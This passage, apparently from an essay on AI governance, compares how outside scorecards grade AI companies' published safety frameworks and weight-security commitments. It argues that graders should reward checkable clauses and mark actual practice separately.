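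Graders who look beyond the frameworks can reach very different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The AI Lab Watch scorecard (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which also covers areas such as safety research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third among the three companies on sharing information. AI Lab Watch gave them 35, 32 and 13 percent for sharing information about risks and incidents, and Stelling and colleagues gave them 77, 64 and 43 percent for their written commitments to share test results.

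The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey and collected press reports, but this wider evidence still falls well short of an inspection because the institute has to assume that official statements are true. As eWeek pointed out in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The best reply to the objection is that outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published. If Google protects its weights far better than its framework recommends, the public benefits, but Google could reduce that protection without breaking a published commitment. A low score for a vague text is therefore fair even when the company's actual security is excellent. California's SB 53 strengthens this reply, because a large developer can now face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework.

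The reply justifies grading the text, but not treating the grade as a measure of security. It also supports a narrower kind of grading than these groups have done. If the purpose is to hold companies to what they wrote, graders should give marks for clauses that can be checked and none for length. G42's "highly unlikely" would then score below a single sentence requiring two people to approve every export of the weights.

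A grader would need a separate mark for practice, based on tests by someone with inside access. Stelling and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that outside audits can hold a company to account even where its public commitments are not firm. Graders would have little to base this mark on for the three companies' protection of their weights, because none of the companies has published the results of an outside test of whether a thief could steal its weights.
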